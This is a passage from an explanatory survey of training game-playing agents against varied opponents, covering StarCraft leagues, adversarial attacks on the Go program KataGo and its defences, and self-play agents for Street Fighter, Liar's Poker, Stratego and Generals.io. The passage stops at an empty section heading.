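Each new adaptive evolutionary exploiter continued training from the stored exploiter whose win rate against the main agent was closest to 50 percent, as long as that rate was between 20 and 50 percent. If no stored exploiter was in that range, the new one started from an imitation network. The main agent therefore kept facing opponents about as strong as itself, and several different strategies could keep developing at the same time.

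In one-week tests with equal hardware, the new exploiters used many more kinds of units and upgrades than those in the copy of AlphaStar's league. By relative population performance, the new league as a whole was only slightly better, but its main agent was clearly stronger and harder to exploit. Handwritten hints, such as a rule to prepare for flying units after seeing one, helped a little more. Another large gain, mostly unrelated to variety, came when Han and colleagues penalized the agents for behaving too differently from copies of themselves saved about twelve hours earlier, which made training faster and more stable.

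The final agent, TStarBot-X, trained for 57 days and won 35 of 36 games against four players. It beat two Master players 11–0 and 13–0, though both were playing Zerg instead of their usual races. It beat one Grandmaster 7–0 over two dates and another 4–1. Like AlphaStar in December 2018, it didn't have to move a camera.

These players each had several games against the agent, but its plan could change from game to game. In half of the games, it received a build order drawn at random from the 25 that worked best for it, and one Grandmaster remarked on its different strategies. Giving a frozen agent a random human plan at the start of each game is an easy way to approximate a mixed strategy. It doesn't remove the agent's blind spots, however, and the Grandmaster who won a game said the agent was bad at handling several things at once.

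### ROA-Star and its sixty games against professionals

Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, found a similar problem when they reimplemented AlphaStar for Protoss. As training went on, its exploiters gradually became unable to beat the main agent. Their version, ROA-Star, gives most exploiters a human build order as a goal, which stays the same until the exploiter starts over. The build orders come from 193 examples that they selected from clusters of similar human games.

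Half of the exploiters are explorative. They start from the imitation network and get a build order that the main agent has trouble carrying out. The main agent probably hasn't practised much against that build order in self-play. Another 30 percent are exploitative. They start as copies of the main agent and specialize in one of its most successful build orders, so they look for weaknesses in the details of combat. The other 20 percent are ordinary exploiters without a goal.

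AlphaStar's reward for following a build order didn't work well for unusual plans, because the agent could earn most of it by making the common units on the list and skipping the few that the plan depended on. Huang and colleagues instead reward explorative exploiters for each correct item up to the first mistake, and add a training signal towards the item they should have made. They tried both methods on six difficult build orders of twenty items or fewer. The exploiters never learned to produce the last item with AlphaStar's reward, but with the new method, those that got everything else right produced it 50 to 80 percent of the time.

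ROA-Star also has a separate network that predicts what the opponent is building from what ROA-Star's own units have seen. The agent gets a reward when scouting makes these predictions more accurate. This helped most against an attack with Stalkers, a Protoss ground unit. The copy of AlphaStar won 22 percent of its games against an agent that specialized in this attack, and adding the predictions and the scouting reward raised that to 52 percent.

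To see which changes mattered, Huang and colleagues trained several versions for five days each and measured each main agent's win rate against its most difficult opponent among the others. The copy of AlphaStar won only 6 percent of these games. Giving exploiters random build orders raised the win rate to 12 percent, and choosing the build orders as ROA-Star does raised it to 21 percent. Opponent modelling by itself raised it to 19 percent. Both changes together raised it to 50 percent, more than the separate gains would suggest. This is plausibly because an agent learns more from varied exploiters when it can tell which plan it is facing.

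After ten days of training, the gap between average and worst results was striking.

| Main agent after ten days | Average win rate | Worst win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of AlphaStar | 70.2% | 1% |
| ROA-Star | 84.1% | 44% |

The opponents were all the agents from both leagues, so each main agent had trained against some of them but not the others. ROA-Star's league had the more varied exploiters. The copy had also trained for only about 5 percent as many steps as DeepMind's main agents, so the 1 percent is weak evidence about the AlphaStar that played on the ladder.

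Huang and colleagues then froze a ROA-Star agent after 50 days of training and tested it in a way that DeepMind had not. They hired three professionals, Jieshi, Cyan and MacSed, who ranked between 19th and 39th among the world's Protoss players. Each played 20 games against the agent in two sessions a week apart. The players could watch recordings during breaks, and the researchers encouraged them to try different ways of finding the agent's weaknesses. Jieshi and MacSed chose to be paid three times as much for a win as for a loss.

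ROA-Star drew 10–10 with Jieshi and MacSed and beat Cyan 12–8. Its win rate was highest at the start and fell as the professionals learned more about it. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that consistently beat it, and this is strong evidence that it wasn't vulnerable to a simple trick like the ones that beat OpenAI's one-against-one bot.

The overall score understates the decline, however, because it includes the early games. ROA-Star was ahead of each of the three players after five games, so it won at least nine of those fifteen games. That leaves at most 23 wins in the other 45 games, and at most seven in the last fifteen games against each of Jieshi and MacSed. The decline could be partly chance, and twenty games may not have been enough for the players to finish learning. ROA-Star also did worse the second time in a second pair of matches, against herO, the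 world's second-ranked Protoss player, winning the first match 2–0 and losing the second 2–1.

### Rewarding agents for being different

Specific exploiters and goal-conditioned ones both depend on human games for their variety. Without such data, the easiest way to try to get a varied population is to train several agents from different random seeds, but they often turn out alike. *PopGen* (2026) tested this in a cooperative game where two partners must meet at one of four landmarks. It trained a group of four pairs by self-play, from different seeds, and repeated this five times. Only one group used all four landmarks, and in another group every pair went to the same one.

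Developers can also add opponents trained in different ways. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent races against its own past versions three-quarters of the time and against a fixed league of twenty others the rest of the time. Four members of that league learned only to set fast laps and ignore other racers. The stated reason for this mix is that opponents from self-play tend to favor the same strategies.

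A diversity objective directly rewards a new agent for being different from existing ones. To avoid rewarding redundant agents, *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (2023) measures how far a new policy is from every mixture of the existing ones. It adds a bonus for this distance to PSRO's usual reward for winning.

In a population of Rush and Safe, Greedy would earn such a bonus, but so would attacking with workers alone. The method still depends on the reward for winning to distinguish between them.

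*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* compared this approach with others on small card and dice games, giving every method the same number of game steps. It measured population exploitability, which is the exploitability of the best possible mixture of the population's policies. In the largest game, a 13-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, the diversity bonus helped with three of four ways of weighting the opponents. With uniform weights, population exploitability fell from 0.230 to 0.149. With equilibrium weights, it rose from 0.193 to 0.211, a difference well within the variation between runs.

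The paper's own method did much better, reaching 0.046. In each round, it trains several candidate policies against different mixtures of opponents, which makes the candidates differ. It then estimates how exploitable the population would be with each candidate added, and keeps the one that makes it least exploitable. Adding a diversity bonus to this method helped most in Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, and gave small or inconsistent gains elsewhere. So variety seems to work well for generating candidates but poorly for choosing among them. Estimating exploitability requires training a strong opponent for each candidate population, though, which would take a great deal of computation in a game like StarCraft.

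### New strategies from language models

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about games and can write a strategy as a computer program. This lets them switch directly from one plan to another, while a neural network in training changes in small steps that each have to improve its play.

*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) compared ways of using this ability in a game where a pursuer tries to catch an evader. The simplest version keeps one program per side, and a language model repeatedly tries to improve each against the other. Another version collects programs that differ from each other, regardless of how well they play. The third adds a new program to the collection if it is different enough, or if it beats the most similar program already there. This combined version did best overall, but the simplest one also surpassed strong human-designed strategies,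 so a varied collection wasn't necessary for that. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) selects for strength instead, adding a new program to its pool only if it wins more than 60 percent of its games against the programs already there.

Varied opponents don't necessarily produce varied agents. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. Each new program had to do well against all the earlier ones. The programs became generally more robust, but those from separate runs behaved increasingly alike. An agent can apparently learn to counter many strategies while using only a few itself.

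Information about opponents seems to make the largest difference. In the repeated rock-paper-scissors experiments described earlier, Hennes and colleagues asked a language model for new programs to beat a growing population, then tested the results against the 43 tournament programs. When the model saw its opponents' code and could revise its answers, the resulting mixture gained an average of 160 points per match and lost 38 to its worst opponent. When the model knew only the rules, the mixture still gained an average of 135 points, but its worst loss was 614 out of a possible 1,000. An opponent who could choose the right program would therefore beat this second mixture very easily.

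The equilibrium mixture often put nearly all its weight on one recent program, and a counter to that program alone could be weak against the rest. Hennes and colleagues generally got better results by always showing the model the top five programs. They leave open whether the method can scale to StarCraft or Stratego, where the state of the game and the opponents' strategies are much harder to describe to a language model.

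## Adversaries trained to beat one frozen agent

Exploiters in a league have to find weaknesses in agents that are still improving. Weaknesses are easier to find in an agent that has stopped changing, so researchers can freeze one agent, the victim, and train a new one, the adversary, only to beat it. Because the victim's policy is fixed, they can train the adversary with ordinary reinforcement learning, as if the victim were part of the game's rules.

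The adversary's win rate is only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, because a better adversary might win more often. For the same reason, a failed attack does not show that the victim has no serious weakness. The adversary may have trained too briefly, settled on a poor plan or never tried the right one.

In 2017, Lisý and Bowling applied a similar test to poker programs. Their method, local best response, uses search instead of training to find a lower bound on how exploitable a program is. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that it doesn't work for Go because it relies on rules of thumb specific to poker.

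An adversary can have a high win rate because it is a stronger player, as Rerun was against OpenAI Five, rather than because it has found a particular weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a cycle in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats ordinary players, and ordinary players beat the adversary. They also tracked how much compute they used, since anyone with enough hardware can beat a program by training a stronger one.

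### The first attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. Touching stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program uses it to search through possible continuations before each move. The search consists of visits, each of which adds roughly one position to the tree of continuations. Without search, the 2022 network they attacked plays at about the level of a weak professional. They estimate that it is superhuman with more than about 128 visits per move.

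The adversary started with a random network, which would lose almost every game against a competent opponent, so Wang and colleagues first matched it with early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. They also changed its search. KataGo's search predicts the opponent's replies using KataGo's own network. The adversary's search used the victim's network instead, so it could find moves that exploited the victim's mistakes. This required the researchers to be able to run the victim's network on any position they chose.

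The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Its training used 0.13 percent as much computing power as KataGo's. The adversary took one corner and left scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed too early, and the adversary passed too, which ends a game of Go. The adversary won on points because, under the computer scoring rules KataGo used, an area containing enemy stones doesn't count as territory. People normally remove such hopeless stones before counting, so this trick depends heavily on the scoring rules.

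The adversary also stopped working once KataGo used as few as 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then programmed KataGo not to pass when passing could affect the result. The adversary lost every game against this version, so they trained a new adversary.

### The cyclic attack

The second adversary won by capturing groups that form a closed ring. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker builds a small group that looks dead, meaning that KataGo should be able to capture it.
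2. KataGo surrounds the small group, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from the outside, while KataGo mostly plays elsewhere.
4. The attacker takes away the ring's liberties. KataGo doesn't defend until it is too late, and the attacker captures the whole ring.

The attacker gives up a lot of territory but must keep enough of the board for the capture to decide the game. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 90 percent before move 10. The adversary started its small group on move 20 and began surrounding KataGo's stones on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Someone who had played Go for a few months might have found the saving moves.

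In most games the adversary won, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stayed above 99 percent for a long time and then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. The table gives the adversary's results against KataGo without the rule about passing. The adversary used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
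| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any person, yet its exploitability is at least 47 points out of a possible 50. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two rows are less precise, since 36 wins in 50 games could reflect a true win rate anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent.

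More search helps. In eight of ten positions where KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move when Wang and colleagues gave it 500,000. But the adversary had trained against opponents with up to 131,072 visits and had learned to set its traps further ahead. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits per move, it didn't find the right move even with a billion.

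The adversary is a bad Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. Wang and colleagues also let the public play it online for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it had a beginner's rank. It even had trouble with a much weaker early version of KataGo, which often made unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do. Some of these moves happened to save the group under attack.

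### A person uses the same attack

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's game records and then tried the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that someone outside the team had set up. It was the strongest bot available on the KGS Go Server at the time. The sample is small, but the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the true win rate is about 68 percent.

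Pelrine also won after giving the bot three, five and nine extra stones at the start. Wang and colleagues write that a professional with a nine-stone advantage would almost never lose to any human or computer. The attack also worked against KataGo with 100,000 visits per move. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, KataGo was using a network that its creator, David Wu, had just released. Other people have since used cyclic attacks to beat the Go programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

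People had used KataGo as a playing partner and to analyse games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited this weakness before their adversary found it, even though it is easy to explain and copy. This should lower our confidence in tests like OpenAI Five's four-day arena, because years of public play had failed to reveal a serious weakness in KataGo.

### Three ways of defending KataGo

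KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of the program's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. The original adversary soon lost all 50 test games against a new network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against networks trained this way, and it used a slightly different cyclic attack to win 47 percent of its games against one that used 4,096 visits.

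Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retested this defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* after KataGo had trained with it for longer. They also tested two other defences, and trained new adversaries against each defended network.

| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 network | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
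| The same network | Cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic attack with a bigger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| The same network | Cyclic attack with a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic attack from the final adversary | 4,096 | 59% |
| The same network | Cyclic attack from the final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
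| A vision transformer | Adapted cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Training KataGo on attack positions made it immune to the original adversary, but a new adversary used a different method, called the gift attack. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but that would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. The adversary can then rescue a group that had looked dead. Training this adversary took about 6 percent as much computing power as training the defended network. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more, and a person could prevent it by not offering the two stones.

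In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the new cyclic attack to KataGo's training. The May network still lost to another cyclic attack, with a longer and larger ring.

**Repeated rounds of attack and defence** work more like a league. Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training a network against a frozen adversary and training the adversary against the improved network. In each round, about 18 percent of the network's training games were against the latest adversary, and the rest were self-play. With at least a modest amount of search, the final network almost always beat every adversary from earlier rounds. The last adversary still beat it, though it was trained with about a quarter as much computing power.

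Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary that had never played any of the intermediate networks. It won 81 percent of its games when the final network used 512 visits, but only 4 percent when it used 4,096. The defence made the network harder to attack, at least for an adversary starting from outside the series. It also seems to have made the network worse at normal Go. When both used 4,096 visits, the original 2022 network won 66 percent of its games against the defended one.

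In this series, the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did fairly poorly against the networks they had trained to beat. The final adversary then beat those same networks, even when the networks used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. If the researchers had stopped after round five, the failed attack would have made a vulnerable network look safe.

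The third defence was **a different network architecture**. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which might fail for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached about the level of the best human players with 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals.

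The original adversary won 2.5 percent of its games against this program at 512 visits, although it had trained only against KataGo. After further training, it won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. Convolutional networks therefore can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, but they didn't test a program trained without it.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, KataGo's *Extra Networks* download page still described neural networks for Go as weak at handling very large groups and capturing races, in which two groups each try to capture the other first. Cyclic attacks usually involve a large group, though the description doesn't mention rings.

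AI Sensei, a company that offers game analysis, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that KataGo has since also released networks based on transformers, and that they play much better. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues tested was smaller and had trained for less time, so the new networks may be harder to attack. But the tests of that earlier transformer give no reason to think that changing the architecture alone would remove the weakness.

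In July 2026, KataGo lost a match 2–1 to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, under conditions unlike those of a loss to a trained adversary. Shin received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. After losing the first game badly, Shin chose a long opening sequence in the second that filled much of the board, leaving KataGo less room to catch up, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) describes the third game as a contest for territory without a fierce fight in the middle.

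Shin therefore seems to have won by protecting the initial lead, so the match doesn't show whether cyclic attacks still work. It is better evidence of what ordinary skill can do against KataGo, since the best player in the world won narrowly with two extra stones. Pelrine, using the cyclic attack, had beaten an older KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone head start.

### Which kind of diversity would help

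Varying KataGo's openings wouldn't fix its blind spot, because the attacker only needs room to build a ring of stones, and nearly every opening leaves enough. Wang and colleagues' adversary managed it even on 12×12 boards.

Choosing a Go program at random for each game, much as DeepMind changed agents between MaNa's games, would help against the trained adversary. The adversary had learned to exploit the details of one network's replies, and without further training it won only 6 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Random choice would help less against people, who have beaten all of these programs with the same basic idea. Pelrine, for example, understood the plan and could adjust it.

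Training against more varied opponents is a more promising remedy. In self-play, both sides misjudge rings in the same way. A player that evaluates an endangered ring as safe has no reason to attack it, so its opponent never learns to defend one. An opponent with different weaknesses could break this pattern.

But the nine rounds of attack and defence did include such opponents, and the network still lost to new versions of the attack. The rings differed in their size and position and in the shape of the small group inside. These differences hardly matter to a person, because the defence is always to capture the small group before the attacker captures the ring. The network apparently learned to handle the examples it had seen without learning this general rule. Diverse training opponents can make up for that only if they cover nearly all the variants, and finding new attacks takes a lot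 of computing power. In Tseng and colleagues' experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defenders.

Tseng and colleagues suggest faster ways of finding attacks, as well as population methods such as PSRO, which might discover the cyclic attack without human help. They didn't try either on KataGo.

### Frozen agents in Street Fighter

Experiments with the fighting game Street Fighter II give some evidence on how well population methods work. They appear in Ding's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in a chapter based on a 2024 paper with Wenzhe Li, Seth Karten and Chi Jin. In the game, two characters punch, kick and block until one runs out of health or time is up. The agents saw only the screen, and both sides played the same character, Ryu.

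The researchers first trained an agent with PPO against the game's hardest built-in opponent. They then compared five ways of training agents against each other, including fictitious self-play, PSRO and an AlphaStar-style league. In the simplest method, independent PPO, two agents learned at the same time. For each method, the researchers froze the agent with the highest Elo rating on each side of the screen and trained a PPO adversary against it until the adversary stopped improving.

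| Training method | Elo, left / right | Adversary's win rate, left / right |
|---|---|---|
| PPO against the built-in opponent only | not given | 99% / 99% |
| Independent PPO | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

The agents from the league and from PSRO were harder to exploit than the one trained only against the built-in opponent. But the adversaries still won at least 88 percent of games against every agent, so the improvement was small. It is also uncertain, because the researchers repeated each test only three times and some win rates varied by about five points.

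Elo ratings were a poor guide to exploitability here. On the left side, the league agent was rated 600 points higher than the independent PPO agent, yet the adversaries' win rates against the two differed by only two percentage points. The league had also trained for more than ten times as many steps. Its extra training helped against the other agents in the comparison but did little to protect it from an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

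Ding reports that people could also beat the agents fairly consistently with simple strategies, such as staying in a defensive posture and using low kicks at the right moments. The agents did sometimes respond sensibly, for instance by blocking when a person attacked. Ding doesn't give the number of players or games, so readers can't estimate a win rate or tell how quickly people found this routine. The result still adds to those from the trained adversaries, because it shows that people could easily exploit at least some of the agents' weaknesses.

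These results don't show that leagues are generally ineffective. The agents had no human games to learn from, and such games had helped AlphaStar a lot. Most agents in the table were also rated below the hardest built-in opponent, which scored 1,395 on the left and 1,541 on the right. A stronger league might have produced agents with fewer weaknesses.

### Liar's Poker

Researchers can also use a trained adversary to measure whether an agent becomes harder to exploit during training. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Reasoning* for Solly, an agent that learned Liar's Poker by self-play. Each player holds a hidden set of digits and bids on all the hands together. A bid of "four 2s", for example, means the hands contain at least four 2s in total. The next player must challenge the bid or make a higher one. If everyone else challenges, the bidder can stand by the bid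 or, in some cases, make a new one. The bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the final bid was right and loses one unit to each if it was wrong.

Dewey and colleagues used a small version of the game with three players, each holding three digits from 1 to 3. They saved copies of Solly at different points in its training, then trained new adversaries for a million steps, each against two instances of the same copy. The adversary earned about 1 unit per round against a copy that had trained for 10,000 steps, but about 0.25 against later ones. A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2.

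The drop suggests that self-play made Solly less exploitable, but these rewards are only lower bounds on exploitability. A more experienced Solly may have been harder for this type of adversary to learn to beat. An adversary with a network four times as wide did no better, so network size probably wasn't the problem. Dewey and colleagues don't report trying a different learning method or much longer training. The minimax guarantee also doesn't apply with three players, so the reward doesn't measure exploitability in quite the same sense as in a two-player game.

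In the two-player version, which allows a clearer comparison, the adversary won 56 percent of 1,000 hands, a much smaller advantage than in Go or Street Fighter. Five elite human players, who had played for high stakes on Wall Street, won 52 of 100 hands against Solly, which isn't reliably different from half. Each played only 20 hands, so they had little chance to work out how often Solly bluffed.

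## Self-play without a population in Stratego and Generals.io

The strongest evidence that an agent can do without a varied population of opponents comes from games with hidden information, where opponents can exploit predictable habits. Rudolph and colleagues found that PSRO and neural fictitious self-play did no better than ordinary self-play in small games. Two agents trained with a similar form of self-play have since beaten the best human players at Stratego, a board game, and Generals.io, an online strategy game, over long series of games.

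### Comparing algorithms by exact exploitability

Rudolph and colleagues used five games: a version of Liar's Dice, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. (In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.) A player can face 6 million to 27 million distinguishable situations in these games, compared with 936 in Leduc poker, a common test game.

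For each algorithm and game, they ran 50 random settings three times each. They then ran the best five settings ten more times with new random seeds, because the best result in a large search may be due to luck. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

On their scale, an exploitability of 0 means no opponent can do better than break even, and 1 means a best response wins every game. In tic-tac-toe with hidden marks, half of the PSRO settings scored about 0.99 or higher, and nine in ten scored about 0.79 or higher. Magnetic mirror descent, which is PPO with an extra term that limits each update, scored about 0.14 by an approximate measure. If draws count as half a win, a best response would score 57 percent against a policy at 0.14 and almost 90 percent against one at 0.79.

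Ten million steps aren't enough for many rounds of PSRO, and training each policy for up to 20 times as long made the results worse. PSRO sometimes solved one version of Hex perfectly, but the first player in that version has a fixed plan that always wins, so there is no need to mix strategies. Fictitious play was slow even with exact best responses. After 512 rounds of each method, exploitability in hidden tic-tac-toe was about 250 times as high with fictitious play as with the best exact method tested.

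Rudolph and colleagues expected the general-purpose algorithms to win, so they say readers should look closely at how they tuned the others. They tested only the original versions of PSRO and neural fictitious self-play, which have dozens of successors. Four of the five games are fairly similar, and preliminary tests suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving beyond 10 million steps.

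Their results also suggest why PPO had looked poor in earlier comparisons. PPO did best when the bonus for random play had a weight between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven popular software libraries are between 0 and 0.01.

### How a bonus for randomness stops the cycle

The usual measure of randomness is entropy. For a player who picks plan $i$ with probability $p_i$, it is

$$H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,$$

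which is 0 for a player who always picks the same plan and highest when all plans are equally likely. An agent with an entropy bonus maximizes

$$p^\top A q+\alpha H(p)$$

instead of its win rate alone, where $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus. Its best response is then no longer a single plan. It picks each plan with a probability proportional to $e^{(Aq)_i/\alpha}$, so better plans are more likely but none disappears.

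This does little for a bot that trains against fixed opponents. In the game of Rush, Greedy and Safe, with $\alpha=0.1$ and a pool of 90 percent Greedy and 10 percent Safe, the bot rushes in 89 percent of games instead of all of them. A person who plays Safe still wins 75 percent of the time. The bonus alone would therefore probably not have stopped TStarBot1 from rushing.

In self-play, the opponent changes along with the agent, so the policy can cycle without a bonus. The bonus pulls the policy back towards equal probabilities at each update, and the cycling dies out if the updates are small enough. In the example, self-play settles at 27 percent Rush, 33 percent Greedy and 40 percent Safe, with an exploitability of only 1.7 points. With $\alpha=0.01$, it settles almost exactly at the equilibrium mix, with an exploitability of 0.1 points.

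A small bonus therefore gives a better final policy, but it damps the swings more slowly and requires smaller updates. One solution is to start with a large bonus and large updates, then reduce both.

Some theory supports this for larger games too. In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved that one such method approaches an equilibrium of the game as modified by the regularizing term. The guarantee covers the best version that training produces, which may not be the last one.

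### DeepNash, the forerunner in Stratego

In Stratego, two players secretly arrange 40 pieces each on a 10×10 board and then take turns moving them. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights, and the higher rank usually wins. Whoever captures the enemy Flag wins. There are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements. If a player always hid the Flag in the same corner, opponents would soon learn to attack there.

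*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) presented DeepNash, a DeepMind agent that learned by self-play without human games. Its training penalizes each player for moving away from a reference policy. Once self-play settles, the resulting policy becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. With an initial reference policy that almost always shows heads, the first round settles with one player showing heads 90 percent of the time and the other 26 percent. Repeating the process brings both towards the equilibrium of 50 percent.

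DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon in April 2022 and ranked third there. But Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that this test was too easy. Most strong players had already left Gravon, and the remaining ones didn't know that they were playing a bot whose fixed strategy they could exploit repeatedly. When people at the 2023 world championship played DeepNash, it won 19 games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it faced. These opponents were both stronger and better informed, so it's unclear which explains DeepNash's lower win rate.

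### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues built a Stratego agent, Ataraxos, that also trained only against itself. *Nature* published the work in 2026. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

One of its networks arranges the pieces and another moves them. Both receive a reward for staying fairly random, and this reward shrinks during training along with the size of the updates. The team found that reducing the reward too slowly left the agent weak. Reducing it too quickly brought fast early gains, but then the policy lost its randomness, struggled to learn more and was often easy to exploit. This closely links exploitability to lost variety, although the team observed it during development, not in a controlled test.

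Before each move, Ataraxos also searches:

1. A separate network, trained on self-play games, guesses the ranks of the opponent's hidden pieces. The program draws a number of complete guesses from it.
2. For every legal move, the program plays out possible continuations 40 moves deep, about 1,000 in total, with the move network choosing for both sides.
3. It averages the network's estimates of the resulting positions, which gives each move a value.
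4. It makes the moves with higher values more likely and draws one at random.

The final step stays close to the network's original probabilities. If the search gives one move an expected win rate one percentage point higher than another's, that move becomes about 2.5 times as likely relative to the other. When Sokota and colleagues removed this constraint, the agent's Elo rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, far below the 2,095 it had without search. The opponent in the imagined continuations always plays like Ataraxos, so an unconstrained search picks moves that exploit quirks of Ataraxos's network that real opponents don't share.

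The main test was a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt, had three weeks to study its play between games, and earned $100 for every win and $50 for every draw on top of a $1,000 fee. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Since Niemeijer won only once, he can't have found a reliable way to beat it, except perhaps at the very end. The project's website, Ataraxos, has recordings of all 20 games. At the 2025 world championship, visitors played another 40 games against Ataraxos and won two.

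Twenty games may still be too few to learn a subtle tendency. Sokota and colleagues trained a separate agent for Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces per player, and ran longer series with it.

| Version of the agent | Opponent and world rank | Won–lost–drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | Axel Hangg, 4th | 29–17–4 |
| Without search | Sébastien Crot, 3rd | 36–12–2 |
| Without search | Pim Niemeijer, 1st | 26–21–3 |
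| With search | Pim Niemeijer, 1st | 31–14–5 |

By the last series, Niemeijer had already played 50 games against the same arrangement network and a similar style of play. The agent's score against Niemeijer still rose from 55 to 67 percent, counting draws as half a win. The search had made the agent stronger, so Niemeijer may have learned something that helped less than the search helped the agent. Separate results for the first and second half of each series would help show whether Niemeijer was learning, but Sokota and colleagues give only the totals.

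### A Generals.io agent that only met its current self

Generals.io is closer to StarCraft. Two players move armies simultaneously, every half second, on a grid of up to 23×23 cells that is partly hidden by fog. Each player has a general that produces soldiers, and a player whose general is captured loses the game. Taking more land increases production. A player can give up 40 to 50 soldiers to capture a castle, which produces more soldiers later but leaves the player weaker for a while. A scoreboard shows both sides' total land and soldiers, so players can partly infer what the fog hides.

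In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) deliberately left out most of what AlphaStar's league had added. The current policy played both sides of every training game, and training used no past versions, exploiters or human games. Its reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with nothing for gaining land or soldiers. The researchers used PPO with an entropy bonus to keep the policy from narrowing its choice of actions too early.

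An untrained agent that moves at random almost never captures a distant general, so the first training games started with the generals two to six steps apart. The distance then grew in five stages until it matched the real game. Training took seven days on four GPUs and covered about 40 billion turns.

The network they deployed was a running average of the versions that training produced. If $\theta_t$ stands for the network's parameters after iteration $t$, the average is

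$$\bar\theta_t=0.999\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+0.001\,\theta_t.$$

The last 1,000 iterations, about four hours of training, make up 63 percent of the averaged network. In three large training runs, this network beat the latest version in every comparison from iteration 4,000 onwards. Its lead averaged 65 Elo points and was 32 at the end, when it would win about 55 percent of games.

Straka and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. The average smooths out abrupt changes from single updates, and it may also preserve ways of beating opponents that the latest version no longer meets. If the latter is right, averaging is a substitute for storing old opponents that needs very few computing resources. But these games only compare the average with the latest version, so they can't separate the two effects. Ataraxos also used averaged parameters, and Sokota and colleagues found that this made training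 runs more consistent, with similar or better strength.

### Two months on the public ladder

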